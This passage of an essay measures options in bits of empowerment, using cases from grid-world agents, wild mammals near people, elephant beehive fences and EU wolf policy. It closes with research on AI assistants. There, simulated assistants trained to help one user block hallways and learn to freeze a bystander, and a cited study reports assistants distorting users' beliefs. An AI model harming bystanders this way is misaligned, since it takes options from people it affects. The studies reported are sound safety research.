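| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The short-sighted agents valued each future step at a tenth of the step before, so they cared about little beyond the next move. The ban reduced the conflict between them because standing next to each other now restricted both, which gave them a shared interest in keeping apart. In one position where they were adjacent, the human agent's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640.

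The ban made the conflict worse for the far-sighted agents, which valued each step at 99% of the one before. The AI agent could now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor by standing at its exit. The AI agent's POWER was highest in positions where it could do this, and the human agent's POWER was very low there. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared quite suddenly as they made the agents more far-sighted. The same rule about space can therefore align two agents' interests when they are short-sighted but bring them into conflict when they are far-sighted.

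Two agents with unrelated goals were usually in conflict in this maze, but the conflict was never close to constant-sum. Even the strongest correlation, −0.54, is far from −1. At that correlation, differences in one agent's POWER account for only about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the other's.

Some of the conflict also comes from how the researchers assigned rewards. Each agent had a separate reward for every pair of positions, so when one agent moved, it changed what every cell was worth to the other. Their interests therefore clashed even when neither could block the other. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, their interests would not have clashed until the researchers banned sharing cells.

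The AI agent's advantage has a similar origin. It learned second, against an opponent that could no longer adapt, so the order of training helped determine which agent could exploit the other. That order may be realistic for fast and slow learners, but it doesn't justify favouring the AI agent's claim to the corridor. Harris and Suo present the results as examples rather than a systematic study, and report that the results depended fairly strongly on the behaviour they gave the AI agent at the start of training.

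### When one side's gain equals the other's loss

A conflict over space is constant-sum, measured in places, when every place has exactly one user and the contest destroys nothing. The first condition fails if a shared room has an empty place or if two neighbours may both borrow an idle tool. The second fails if a contestant is injured. The honeybee queens come close to meeting both conditions, because only one queen can inherit the colony, but if both died of their wounds, neither would inherit it.

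Counting in bits adds another condition. Suppose that one claimant has a places of its own, the other has b, and m more places must go to one of them as a whole. If the first claimant gets them, the total is log₂(a + m) + log₂ b. If the second gets them, it is log₂ a + log₂(b + m). Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them, so the totals are equal only if

$$(a+m)\,b = a\,(b+m)$$

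This simplifies to a = b. The fight over the door in the building was constant-sum because A and B had two rooms each. If A had six rooms of its own and B still had two, the total would be 4.58 bits with the wing open to A and 5.58 bits with it open to B, even though the number of rooms would be the same.

Total empowerment is therefore greater when contested ground goes to the claimant that has fewer places to begin with, such as an animal with nowhere else to go rather than one that already holds a territory. The order of arrival makes no difference, so if two animals differ only in which came first, total empowerment gives no reason to choose either.

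## Human land use and the range of wild mammals

Claimants to a sunspot or a shared room are much alike, but when people and wild mammals want the same land, only people can plough it or run a railway across it. *Moving in the Anthropocene* (Tucker, Böhning-Gaese and colleagues, 2018) reports that people have modified roughly 50 to 70% of the Earth's land surface. Wild mammals have to live in or around these modified areas.

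### Distance as a sign of options

Nobody can list every outcome that a wild animal could bring about, as a modeller can for an agent on a grid. But a GPS collar records how far the animal travels, which is a rough sign of how many places it can reach. If those places fill a circle around the animal, halving the distance leaves a quarter of the area, a loss of 2 bits whether the animal is a mouse or an elephant.

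The distance an animal travels can be a misleading measure of its empowerment, mainly because a tracking collar records what the animal does, which is closer to effective empowerment than to empowerment. A deer that finds enough food for the winter at one feeding station may stay near it even though every path is still open. Conversely, animals have to walk further where food is scarce. Distance also doesn't measure what an animal can do when it arrives, such as find a mate, sleep safely or keep the company of others, which Nussbaum counts among its capabilities.

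### Shorter journeys near people

Tucker and colleagues collected GPS records of 803 animals from 57 species, weighing from half a kilogram to nearly four tonnes. They matched each position with the Human Footprint Index, which combines buildings, farmland, roads, night-time lights and other signs of people into a score from 0 to 50. They measured the straight-line distance between an animal's positions at intervals from one hour to ten days, and adjusted for body size, diet and the amount of vegetation.

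The table gives their estimates for carnivores over ten days. "Low" means a score of 0, and "high" means 36, which is between the scores for the German town of Freising and for Albany, New York. A long journey is one at the 95th percentile, so only one in twenty journeys is longer.

| Distance in ten days | Low human footprint | High human footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Median journey | 6.9 km | 3.3 km |
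| Long journey | 21.5 km | 6.6 km |

If the places an animal can reach fill a circle, the drop in median journey length amounts to a loss of 2.1 bits, and the drop in the length of long journeys to a loss of 3.4 bits. Save the Elephants' *Groundbreaking GPS tracking reveals how animals are becoming trapped by humans* gives average journeys for African forest elephants of about 43 kilometres in ten days where people have little influence and 22 kilometres where they have a lot.

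The difference appeared only over eight hours or more. Over one to four hours, animals near people covered as much ground as the others, so they probably walk just as fast but turn back or circle more often. Part of the effect arises because some species that travel very far don't live in heavily settled areas. But within a species, individuals living among more people also moved less.

Tucker and colleagues suggest that roads, fences and broken-up habitat may stop animals from going further, or that crops, feeding stations and water supplies may make it unnecessary. In Slovenia, red deer have smaller home ranges for both reasons. A collar records the same short journey whether an animal has lost options because of a barrier or may have gained some because food is close by, so we can't treat all of the 3.4 bits as a loss.

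### The lockdowns of 2020

The lockdowns of early 2020 removed much of the traffic but left roads and buildings in place, so researchers could separate the effect of people's movements from the effect of what people had built. Tucker, Schipper and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral responses of terrestrial mammals to COVID-19 lockdowns*, compared the movements of 2,300 mammals from 43 species during the first lockdowns with the same period in 2019.

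On average, the animals' ten-day journeys didn't change detectably, but the change varied greatly with the strictness of the lockdown. Long ten-day journeys were 73% longer than the year before in countries that scored about 90 out of 100 for strictness, and 22% to 72% shorter in countries that scored 50 to 70. The researchers suggest that people under milder rules spent more time in parks and other green places, where visits rose by up to 350% in some areas.

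Other results fit the idea that animals had less reason to avoid people during lockdown. Their longest one-hour movements were 12% shorter, perhaps because fewer animals had to run away. In heavily settled areas, animals were also 36% closer to roads. *Understanding mammal avoidance of human settlements*, a follow-up with 586 animals, found that animals in such areas avoided buildings less during lockdown, and found no similar change in other years.

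The 73% increase would make up for a fall of only 42%, less than the 67% fall in long journeys that the 2018 study had linked to a high human footprint, although Tucker and colleagues describe the two changes as similar in size. Journeys that have shrunk by 67% would have to triple to recover. On the circle measure, a strict lockdown restored 1.6 bits where a high footprint had removed 3.2. This comparison is also rough, since the earlier study compared different places and the later one compared different years.

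Evidence from the lockdowns supports a trade-off between people's movement and that of animals. Animals went further where people stayed at home and less far where people crowded into parks. The evidence doesn't show how much movement one side must lose for the other to gain. The researchers knew how strict each country's rules were but not how many people were near each animal, and most of the data came from Europe and North America.

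The trade-off was almost certainly far from constant-sum. During lockdown, people lost visits to offices, restaurants and relatives, and most of those losses did not benefit wild mammals. The animals' gains probably came from quiet roads and woods. A town could provide some of the same quiet by closing a forest road at night, when few people use it. Tucker and colleagues suggest encouraging drivers to change when and how much they travel through places that matter to animals. How people behave may also matter. *Mammals tolerate harmless human presence* compares camera records from Barro Colorado Island in Panama before and during lockdown.

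People could also give up a great deal of movement. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, estimate that human biomass movement is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. But this is a total for humanity, and someone who walks to a field each day may have no more movement to give up than the animals around it.

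### Elephants and small farms

Elephants in parts of Africa leave protected land to eat crops, and a few can ruin a family's harvest in one night. Some people die trying to drive them off, and farmers and wildlife officers kill elephants in response. King, Tiller and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of drought and development on the effectiveness of beehive fences*, studied this conflict beside Kenya's Tsavo parks, where officials recorded an average of 836 cases a year between 2017 and 2021, the most in any region of the country. Kenya's population grew by 59% between 2000 and 2020. Tsavo's elephant population rose from 12,573 to 14,964 during the study, though it was 35,000 before the ivory poaching of the 1980s.

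Researchers tested a fence made of beehives in Lower Sagalla, a farming community 3 kilometres from the unfenced edge of Tsavo East. Real and imitation hives, linked by a wire, hang alternately between posts, one every 10 metres. An elephant that pushes the wire shakes the hives and brings out the bees. According to the University of Oxford (2024), the bees sting elephants around the eyes, mouth and trunk, and people have now hung more than 14,000 hives as elephant deterrents at 97 sites in Africa and Asia.

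The trial of beehive fences began with eight farms in 2012 and grew to 26. Villagers chose the farms that elephants damaged most and the farmers who could least afford the losses. Each farmer had 1 to 1.5 acres behind a beehive fence and a control plot of equal size beside it with only the usual thorn barrier. By the end of 2020, the team had recorded 3,999 approaches by elephants and checked farmers' reports against footprints and camera images.

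| What the elephant did | Approaches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed outside the farm or raided the control plot | 2,649 | 66% |
| Broke through the beehive fence | 1,007 | 25% |
| Walked into the protected plot through a gap | 343 | 9% |

King and colleagues report that the fences deterred 76% of elephants in an average year. But this figure includes every elephant that didn't break the fence, even those that walked in through a gap or ate the crops in the control plot. Only 66% of all the elephants stayed out of the protected plots, and that figure doesn't separate those that left without eating any crops from those that raided a neighboring plot. The researchers also didn't measure how much the elephants ate.

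The reported deterrence rate of 86% for the main growing season is an average of six seasonal rates, so a quiet season counts as much as a busy one. The rate falls to about 79% if every elephant is counted equally, because the fences did worst in the busiest season.

That season followed a drought. In 2017, Sagalla had 288 millimetres of rain instead of the usual 691, and the share of hives with bees fell from over 60% to under 8%. Few elephants broke in at first, probably because little was growing. When good rains came in late 2018, the crops recovered faster than the bees, which occupied only 28% of the hives. Wildlife officers were also driving illegal cattle herds out of the parks, and may have driven elephants out with them. The team recorded 1,833 elephant approaches in three months, and 28% of these elephants broke through the fences. One farmer reported 100 elephants inside his fence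 on one rainy night, which the team could neither confirm nor disprove.

Honey sales didn't cover the cost of the fences either. A fence cost between $550 and $850, while all 26 farms together earned about $2,250 from honey over nine years, or $87 each. The charity Save the Elephants, which ran the trial, donated the hives and wire. Honey alone wouldn't justify the cost for farmers who had to buy their own, though saving a single harvest might.

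Some failures were easier to fix. Many elephants had entered through gaps that farmers left near their houses to keep the bees at a distance. The team closed these gaps with strings of tin cans containing stones, which rattle when an elephant pushes them. Entries through gaps fell from more than 300 between 2014 and 2018 to 16 over the next two years.

Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. King and colleagues cite one in Mozambique in which hives across well-used trails stopped 95% of approaching elephants. In Tanzania's Ngorongoro area, beehive fences did no better than chilli fences, but only two farms took part and few of the hives had bees. Captive elephants in Thailand showed little sign of retreating from bees even when the hives were full.

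### Losses that better design can remove

The Sagalla fences enclose at most 39 acres, in a conservation area of 42,000 square kilometres. Closing so little land reduces an elephant's empowerment by almost nothing. A raid can reduce a family's empowerment far more. If a harvest would have let the family choose among eight plans for the year and a raid leaves it with two, the family loses 2 bits, as much as an elephant would lose if its whole range shrank to a quarter. If the bees are there, the fences can therefore prevent much of the loss to farmers with little loss to elephants.

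How much a fence harms elephants depends more on where it stands than on how much land it encloses. A short fence across the only path between two halves of an elephant's range would halve the area it can reach, reducing its empowerment by one bit. The railway that Kenya built through Tsavo came closer to this than the farms did. Barrier fences ran along the line, and the wildlife underpasses took time to build and elephants took time to find them. King and colleagues think that some elephants stayed among the farms while looking for a way back to the park. This left both elephants and farmers worse off, and finishing the underpasses first would have avoided much of the harm without taking anything from the farmers or the passengers.

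Some of the conflict over food is avoidable too. In 2019, 129 farmers began growing sunflowers, which elephants rarely eat, and raids on the study farms declined that year and the next. The 2020 lockdown may also have contributed to the decline, because it kept tourists and livestock from disturbing elephants inside the parks.

Other losses remain however good the fence is. An elephant and a family can't both eat the same maize, and each new farm takes some land that elephants could have used. As both populations grow, these losses become harder to avoid. King and colleagues call measures such as beehive fences a "sticking plaster" over the larger problem of people spreading into elephant country. An elephant that turns away from the bees may eat a neighbour's crop instead, and only 26 of the 110 farms that villagers had identified as high-conflict sites received a fence.

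### A political settlement over wolves

In Europe, a dispute between livestock farmers and defenders of wolves ended in a change of law. The European Commission, using analysis from *The situation of the wolf (Canis lupus) in the European Union* (Blanco and Sundseth, 2023), put the number of wolves at about 20,300, almost double the 2012 figure (Euronews, 2023). Wolves kill about 65,500 farm animals a year, 73% of them sheep and goats. The EU has 60 million sheep, of which wolves kill 0.065% (Euronews, 2024). That average doesn't reflect the harm to a farmer who loses twenty sheep in one night. Governments paid €18.7 million in compensation (Green European Journal), or about €285 for each animal killed.

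In December 2024, the committee of the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, accepted an EU proposal to lower the wolf's status from "strictly protected" to "protected". The change took effect on 7 March 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/1237* (2025) made the same change in EU law, and governments have until 15 January 2027 to bring it into national law. They may now allow wolf hunting as long as the population stays in good condition, or they may keep the stricter rules. Observador's *ONG pedem à UE que mantenha proteção estrita de lobos* (2025) reports that Portugal, Belgium, Poland and the Czech Republic have announced they will keep them.

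In March 2026, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, voted to allow wolf hunting from July to October in states with many wolves, according to Interia's *Sąsiad Polski legalizuje polowanie na wilki. Parlament podjął decyzję, ruch budzi kontrowersje* (2026). The German government counted about 1,100 attacks in 2024, in which wolves killed or injured 4,300 farm animals. Protecting herds cost €23.4 million.

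The lower status makes sense if the aim is to keep the species alive, since a larger population can survive some hunting. It makes less sense if the options of individual animals matter, because a wolf that is shot loses all its options however many others remain. People also disagree about how many wolves are enough. The Large Carnivore Initiative for Europe, a group of specialists, called the proposal "premature and faulty". *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the Commission has criticised Sweden's reference level as too low, even after Sweden set it at 220 wolves.

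Hunting wolves may not save many sheep. OTS's *Gutachten sorgt für Klarheit* (2026) presents an Austrian expert opinion that losses depend mainly on how well farmers protect their sheep and goats, not on the number of wolves. Animal-welfare and conservation groups commissioned that opinion, so it comes from one side of the dispute. Sybille Klenzendorf of the conservation organisation WWF told reporters that hunting can make matters worse, because young wolves that lose their parents often wander in search of easy prey. If she is right, hunting could reduce wolves' options without benefiting farmers.

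Strict protection also allowed exceptions. In a statement published by UP' Magazine, more than 40 organisations say French authorities have allowed the killing of about 1,500 wolves since 2014. They also mention three legal challenges to the new status before the EU's Court of Justice.

### Rights to territory and habitat

Farmers, hunters and conservationists could lobby over the wolf's status, but wolves and elephants can't lobby for themselves. Several writers have therefore asked what claims wild animals have to land, whatever a parliament decides.

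Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animals form communities that can run their own lives and should have sovereignty over the places where they live. This would protect them against invasion and colonisation, much as sovereignty protects human peoples. They think people should stop settling new wild land, but they start from where people live now and accept that people and animals often have to share territory. In shared territory, they think each side should bear a fair part of the risk the other poses.

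Around Tsavo, this rule gives elephants a strong case against new farms on their routes and against a railway without good crossings. It also lets the people of Sagalla keep their fields and defend them. Its weakness is that accepting present settlements favours whoever had moved in by the time the rule applied, much as an ownership convention favours the first arrival. Need is a good reason to accept Sagalla's farms, since the families have few other ways to live, but that reason wouldn't apply to a rich rancher who settled there on the same day.

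In *Animal Kingdoms* (2017), Steve Cooke bases a right to habitat on animals' interests in the places they depend on. An elephant would then have a strong claim to a path to water in the dry season, because its interest in reaching water is vital. Its claim to a field of maize would be much weaker, because elephants can live without crops if they have enough wild food. This supports keeping the path open and the field closed. A small beehive fence can do both, while a long barrier would block the path too. The principle is harder to apply in a severe drought, when a farming family's stores and the elephants' wild food run out together and both sides have a vital interest in whatever is still growing.

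In *Animal Property Rights* (2015), John Hadley proposes giving wild animals property rights in their territory. Human guardians would exercise these rights for them, and anyone who wanted to change the habitat would have to negotiate with the guardian first. A guardian for Tsavo's elephants could have insisted on working underpasses before the railway's fences went up, and could accept beehive fences at Sagalla in return for an open path past the farms. It is hard to decide what the elephants own. Hadley uses animals' territorial behaviour to set boundaries, which suits a wolf pack better than elephants, whose ranges overlap with one another and with the farms.

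In *Wildlife as Property Owners* (2020), Karen Bradshaw, an American law professor, argues that trusts could hold land for wild animals, just as the law already lets people leave money in trust for a pet. Human trustees would manage the land for the benefit of all the wildlife there. A trust at Tsavo could buy land for a corridor, rent a strip from farmers or pay for hives when honey sales don't cover their cost.

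But a trust can hold only as much land as its donors can afford, so donors' wealth would determine which animals have a home. A rich trust could also buy out families too poor to refuse. And because elephants knock down trees that other animals use, the trustees would need a way to weigh one species against another.

### The priority of poor farmers

In *Radical American Environmentalism and Wilderness Preservation* (1989), the historian Ramachandra Guha argued that India's tiger reserves had transferred resources from the poor to the rich, because villagers had to leave their land while the benefits went mainly to wealthy tourists. Much the same could happen around Tsavo, where only 15% of households in the farming communities have electricity and half of the people are unemployed. Farmers there can lose harvests to elephants, a risk that most people who value the animals from a distance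 do not face.

Need is a better reason for favouring one side than strength or early arrival, because it directly affects how much a loss hurts. Under this standard, the farmers would have first claim to their existing fields, and richer people would pay for the fences and for the crops that elephants still eat. Favouring need also fits the finding that total empowerment rises more when contested ground goes to the claimant with less, if one can compare an elephant's options with a family's.

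Giving farmers priority in their fields doesn't give every poor family a right to clear more land. Each new acre would harm the elephants very little, and the family clearing it might need it badly, but enough clearing would leave the elephants with no range outside the parks. The priority therefore needs a limit, such as keeping new fields off the elephants' main routes and away from their water. Those who want the elephants to keep that land then owe help to the families who would have cleared it.

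Giving farmers priority also does not justify shooting elephants to save crops. Money or food can replace much of what a family loses when elephants eat its harvest, but killing an elephant permanently removes all its options. If a fence fails, the case for compensating the farmer is therefore much stronger than the case for killing the elephant. The answer changes if the elephant is about to kill someone, because that person's loss would also be permanent and no payment could reverse it.

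## An AI assistant that helps one person at a bystander's expense

An AI assistant can take options away from people without anyone intending it, because its designers often have only one person in mind. For example, a hospital robot that helps a nurse also moves among patients, visitors and other staff. If it clears the nurse's way by pushing a trolley across a patient's door, the nurse gains options and the patient loses them. The patient is a bystander, someone the assistant affects but has no instructions to help.

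### Assistants for one person

In *AvE*, Yuqing Du and colleagues tested an assistant on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. In 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid, an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment always made it possible to reach the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. Another assistant, which guessed the goal from the person's movements, also succeeded every time, in an average of 2.57 steps, when it had only two possible goals to consider and one was correct. When it had to treat every square as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time. In the failures, it put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.

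Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. They trained one copilot with an extra reward for the spread of positions the craft could reach by random moves, a rough substitute for empowerment. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the extra reward. But when the researchers gave the extra reward too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land.

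In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Vivek Myers and colleagues extended the approach to larger worlds by training neural networks to estimate how much a person's actions affect later states. They tested their assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in the same kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant and a simulated cook scored 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for the method from *AvE*. Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, increasing a person's effective empowerment raises a lower limit on the person's expected reward. One assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which is rarely true of real people.

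Myers and colleagues warn that having more options can conflict with what people want. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one. The researchers also warn developers to be careful about whose empowerment they maximise, because power has been unequally distributed in the past. Someone could use the method to handicap political opponents by reversing one sign in the formula. The researchers didn't have to choose whom to help in their experiments, because each included only one person.

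### Adding a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, put a second simulated person on the grid. The assistant tries to help one person, the user, and the other is the bystander. Each person earns a reward by reaching a goal, in some layouts after picking up a key. They have nothing to compete for, because both can stand on the same goal square and neither's reward depends on the other's. But they can't walk through each other, and only the assistant can move the boxes that block their way.

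The first version of the paper examined four hand-designed grids in detail. A revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, has Zhang as an additional author, tests many more layouts and defines the harm formally. It compares the assistant with a reference assistant. Let J be the bystander's empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting for less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

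$$J_{\text{bystander}}(\text{assistant}) < J_{\text{bystander}}(\text{reference assistant})$$

In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Whether an assistant disempowers a bystander can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that a bystander has 3 bits of empowerment on average with no assistant, 2.5 bits with one that moves boxes at random and 2.7 bits with the trained assistant. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander compared with no assistant, but not compared with the random one. The opposite can happen if the bystander starts behind a box. A random assistant will sometimes move the box by accident, so an assistant that ignores the bystander can leave them with less empowerment than a random one would, even though it takes nothing away. Having no assistant seems the fairer comparison for a person who never asked for one.

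Some of the assistant's actions are trade-offs, which help the user but harm the bystander. Others may happen to help the bystander, for example by opening a passage that both people use. The revised paper also proves that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses trade-offs often enough for their harm to outweigh all the side benefits.

For example, suppose that each trade-off costs the bystander 0.5 bits and every other action brings the bystander 0.1 bits. If q is the share of trade-offs, the bystander loses overall when

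$$0.5q > 0.1(1-q)$$

so harm follows once more than one action in six is a trade-off. The theorem is close to bookkeeping, since it doesn't say how often an assistant will face such choices or make them. That has to come from experiments.

### How often the bystander loses

The revised experiments used 5-by-5 grids, with 100 layouts in each of four conditions. A program placed walls at random, put the user somewhere with few exits and blocked them with boxes. It gave the bystander a clear route to a goal and placed the remaining boxes away from that route. The simulated user and bystander followed a fixed method for finding the shortest path, while the assistant learned by trial and error.

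Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the condition. Assistants that used goal inference, which empowerment was meant to improve on, did so in 49% to 96%. Each condition had 100 layouts, so chance could shift each rate by up to about ten percentage points, too little to explain differences this large.

The first version presented disempowerment as a danger of objectives that ignore people's goals. In the later figures, assistants that aimed at the user's goal did harm more often, which suggests that the main problem is giving weight to only one person. A likely reason for the difference is that widening the user's choices often means clearing space that the bystander can use too, while getting the user to one particular square requires only one route, so the assistant can leave boxes anywhere else. Wrong guesses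 probably don't explain it, because in the paper's description of the environment, assistants that aim at the user's goal know what it is.

These rates don't show how often a real assistant would harm bystanders, because the program that made the layouts gave the user much to gain and the bystander much to lose. They also don't show how serious the harm was, because the paper counts a slight fall in the bystander's empowerment the same as complete confinement.

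Some of these losses might be acceptable. Suppose the assistant frees a trapped user by leaving a box where it blocks one of the bystander's nine squares. The user can now reach eight squares instead of one, a gain of 3 bits, while the bystander loses 0.17 bits. This counts as disempowerment, but the user's greater need is a good reason for it, as it was for the farmers at Sagalla. That need would be a poor reason to confine the bystander to a single square, because doing so would only reverse their positions.

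### Four ways to lose

The assistants harmed bystanders in four main ways: by narrowing a passage, occupying the bystander's goal, leaving the bystander trapped or freezing the bystander in place.

The clearest case of a narrowed passage comes from the first version of the paper. The assistant learned to push a box to the right, which kept the bystander from leaving a hallway. It could have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did. Yang and colleagues note that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone, which makes the user an unusually clear example of an arbitrary winner. A designer could prevent such harm by having the assistant choose, among equally helpful actions, the one that is best for the bystander.

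An assistant that occupies the bystander's goal can do great harm while barely reducing the bystander's empowerment. If the bystander can reach eight squares and the assistant blocks one, the bystander's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2.81. But if that square is the goal, the bystander loses the whole reward. The assistant doesn't know which square the bystander wants, so even if it took the bystander's empowerment into account, it might block the goal when doing so gave the user slightly more empowerment.

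An assistant that attends only to the user can leave a bystander trapped. People usually judge a robot more harshly for shutting someone in than for walking past someone who was already stuck, but both can count as disempowerment when the assistant is compared with one that acts at random.

The assistant's most direct method was to freeze the bystander. In one of the hand-designed grids, it could move any box and could also stop the bystander from moving for four steps. It got no reward for freezing the bystander, but it did so more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose as the bystander's fell. This is probably because a moving bystander adds noise to the effects of the user's actions, as each of the joined pendulums did for the other. The assistant had no hostile aim, but it behaved much like the game opponent whose designers had told it to reduce the player's options.

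### Why a more capable assistant can do less harm

The larger tests found that a more capable assistant did not always do more harm, as the first version had suggested. In that version, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but it harmed the bystander about as much.

A new ability can add harmless ways to help as well as harmful ones, though the freeze mainly adds a way to harm. If an assistant can only push, the one push that frees the user may send the box into the hallway, where it has to stay. An assistant that can also pull might put the box in a corner. One that can move boxes from a distance never blocks a corridor with its own body.

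Whether the bystander is harmed therefore depends on which actions become available to the assistant and whether it has any reason to choose the harmless ones. An assistant that maximises only the user's empowerment chooses a harmless action if that action increases the user's empowerment most. If a harmful action increases it just as much, the assistant has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Restricting the assistant's abilities is a crude remedy, because it may remove the harmless ways of helping and leave the harmful ones.

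### Counting the bystander's options

Yang and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, an assistant that maximised joint empowerment, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a short conference abstract from the same year, they had hoped for extensions that would let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The fuller results show that protecting the bystander leaves the user worse off.

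The test used 110 versions of the hallway grid, with the keys and goals in different positions. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't push the box into place. This 96% share is much higher than the rates for randomly generated grids because all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. It shows that the people's goals made little difference to this conflict, not that such conflicts are nearly universal.

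The assistant that maximised joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and caused no significant change in the rest. The bystander received more reward than with the first assistant, and the user received less.

Joint empowerment mostly prevented harm to bystanders and improved their position less than these percentages suggest. According to the appendix to the first version, in the layouts where bystanders gained, their empowerment was on average only 2.08% higher than with a random assistant. In the others it was 0.59% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The appendix also reports 51 layouts with a gain and 55 in which the bystander still met the definition of disempowerment, so the share with a gain would be 48%, not 52%.

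Despite the user's loss, joint empowerment gave both people more empowerment and more reward than a random assistant did in the hallway layout that the paper shows in detail. Yang and colleagues first concluded that joint empowerment may not be a good objective for an assistant whose job is to help the user. The revised version adds that a joint-empowerment assistant may fit society's values better because it protects the bystander's agency, and leaves the choice to future work.

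A duty to the user can justify spending the assistant's time on the user's problems and not the bystander's, but buying a robot doesn't give the user a right to block corridors that other people use. An assistant would be consistent with both points if it did nothing to help bystanders but left them no worse off than they would be without it. Maximizing joint empowerment would also require the assistant to give up some of the user's gain whenever the bystander could gain more than the user lost.

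A user may also have practical reasons to accept some loss. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and helps researchers test assistive robots. Evans says that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier. If a robot left the caregiver trapped behind furniture, the user would soon stop using it, and it would then do little to expand the user's options.

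### Two meanings of joint empowerment

Yang and colleagues credit joint empowerment to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but that paper defines it differently. It doesn't add up what each agent can do separately. It measures how much the actions of all the agents together can influence the next state of the world, as if the group were a single organism:

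$$\text{Group empowerment} = \max I(\text{all agents' actions};\ \text{next state})$$

When agents get in each other's way, this figure can be far lower than the sum, as it was for the ten prisoners with one key.

Van der Heiden and colleagues used the group measure as an extra reward for agents that already shared a task. In one test, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. The extra reward increased their success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% and reduced collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%. In a driving simulation with junctions, it reduced collisions between three cars from 12.7% to 5.6%. Agents that crowd together have less room to manoeuvre, so the measure encourages them to give way.

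Success in these tests is weak evidence that the measure would protect a bystander, because the agents shared one reward and none of them could gain at another's expense. If a user and a bystander didn't interfere with each other, both the group measure and the sum would treat 3 bits for one and none for the other as equal to 1.5 bits each. If the assistant counts as a member of the group, it could also score well on the group measure by moving boxes around while both people are stuck. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that its alternative objective would lead an AI system to allocate resources fairly.

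### Gaps between the grids and real life

A grid of 25 squares allows at most 4.64 bits of empowerment, and a single box can remove much of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment in their experiments requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. Homes and hospitals have many bottlenecks, including doors, lifts and narrow corridors, but also more ways around them.

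The bystanders also don't adapt to the assistant. They navigate by a fixed method, so they can't learn to avoid the hallway at certain times, complain to the user or ask the assistant to move. Real people would recover some of their options in these ways, but they can also adapt in ways that hide the harm. A patient who keeps finding a robot in the doorway may stop going to the day room, and closing the room would then no longer reduce the patient's effective empowerment.

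A further difficulty is that the assistant's estimate of empowerment departs from the definition, which covers a whole sequence of actions. The published procedure tries each possible first step, then moves everyone at random, including the assistant, and records where the person ends up. The first version of the paper defends treating people as random movers as a worst-case assumption for an assistant that doesn't know how they behave. But varying only the first step can change which places score best.

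Suppose a person on a long line of squares must step left or right at each of two turns. The person can end up two squares to the left, two squares to the right or back at the start. These three possible positions give the person log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment over two steps. If the person chooses only the first step and the second is random, the final position carries only 0.5 bits of information about that choice.

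If the person instead stands between two closets whose doors lock behind anyone who enters, only two outcomes are possible, so the definition gives 1 bit. The first-step method also gives 1 bit, because nothing later can undo the choice. This method scores the closets twice as high as the open line, although the definition ranks the line higher.

This weakness probably matters less for the worst harms. A person who can't move at all has no empowerment by either method, so freezing or completely confining a bystander lowers both scores. The weakness matters more for small differences between open positions, and the published rates may include some of these because they set no minimum loss. Recalculating empowerment over whole sequences would show how many layouts would be classified differently.

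### Bystanders of language assistants

Most AI assistants today work with text, but they can still affect people who never use them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. Such an assistant may reveal stored information to someone who shares the account, infer sensitive facts about a person the user mentions, or treat a visitor's words as the user's own instruction. The review doesn't show how common these problems are, because it excluded 65 papers that didn't describe an identifiable risk.

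The grid captures these harms only partly. If an assistant acts on a visitor's remark as though the user had said it, the user loses some control over what happens. If it reveals someone's secret, that person can still go to all the same places but may later lose a job or a friend. An estimate of empowerment would include that loss only if it used a long enough horizon and a sensor that covers relationships as well as positions.

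Researchers have more data about effects on users than on bystanders. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' view of reality, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. This kind of disempowerment differs from losing options. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common in those about personal matters such as relationships, where some users appeared to follow the assistant's scripts word for word. A partner or relative addressed with such a script is also a bystander, but the study covered only the user's beliefs, values and actions.

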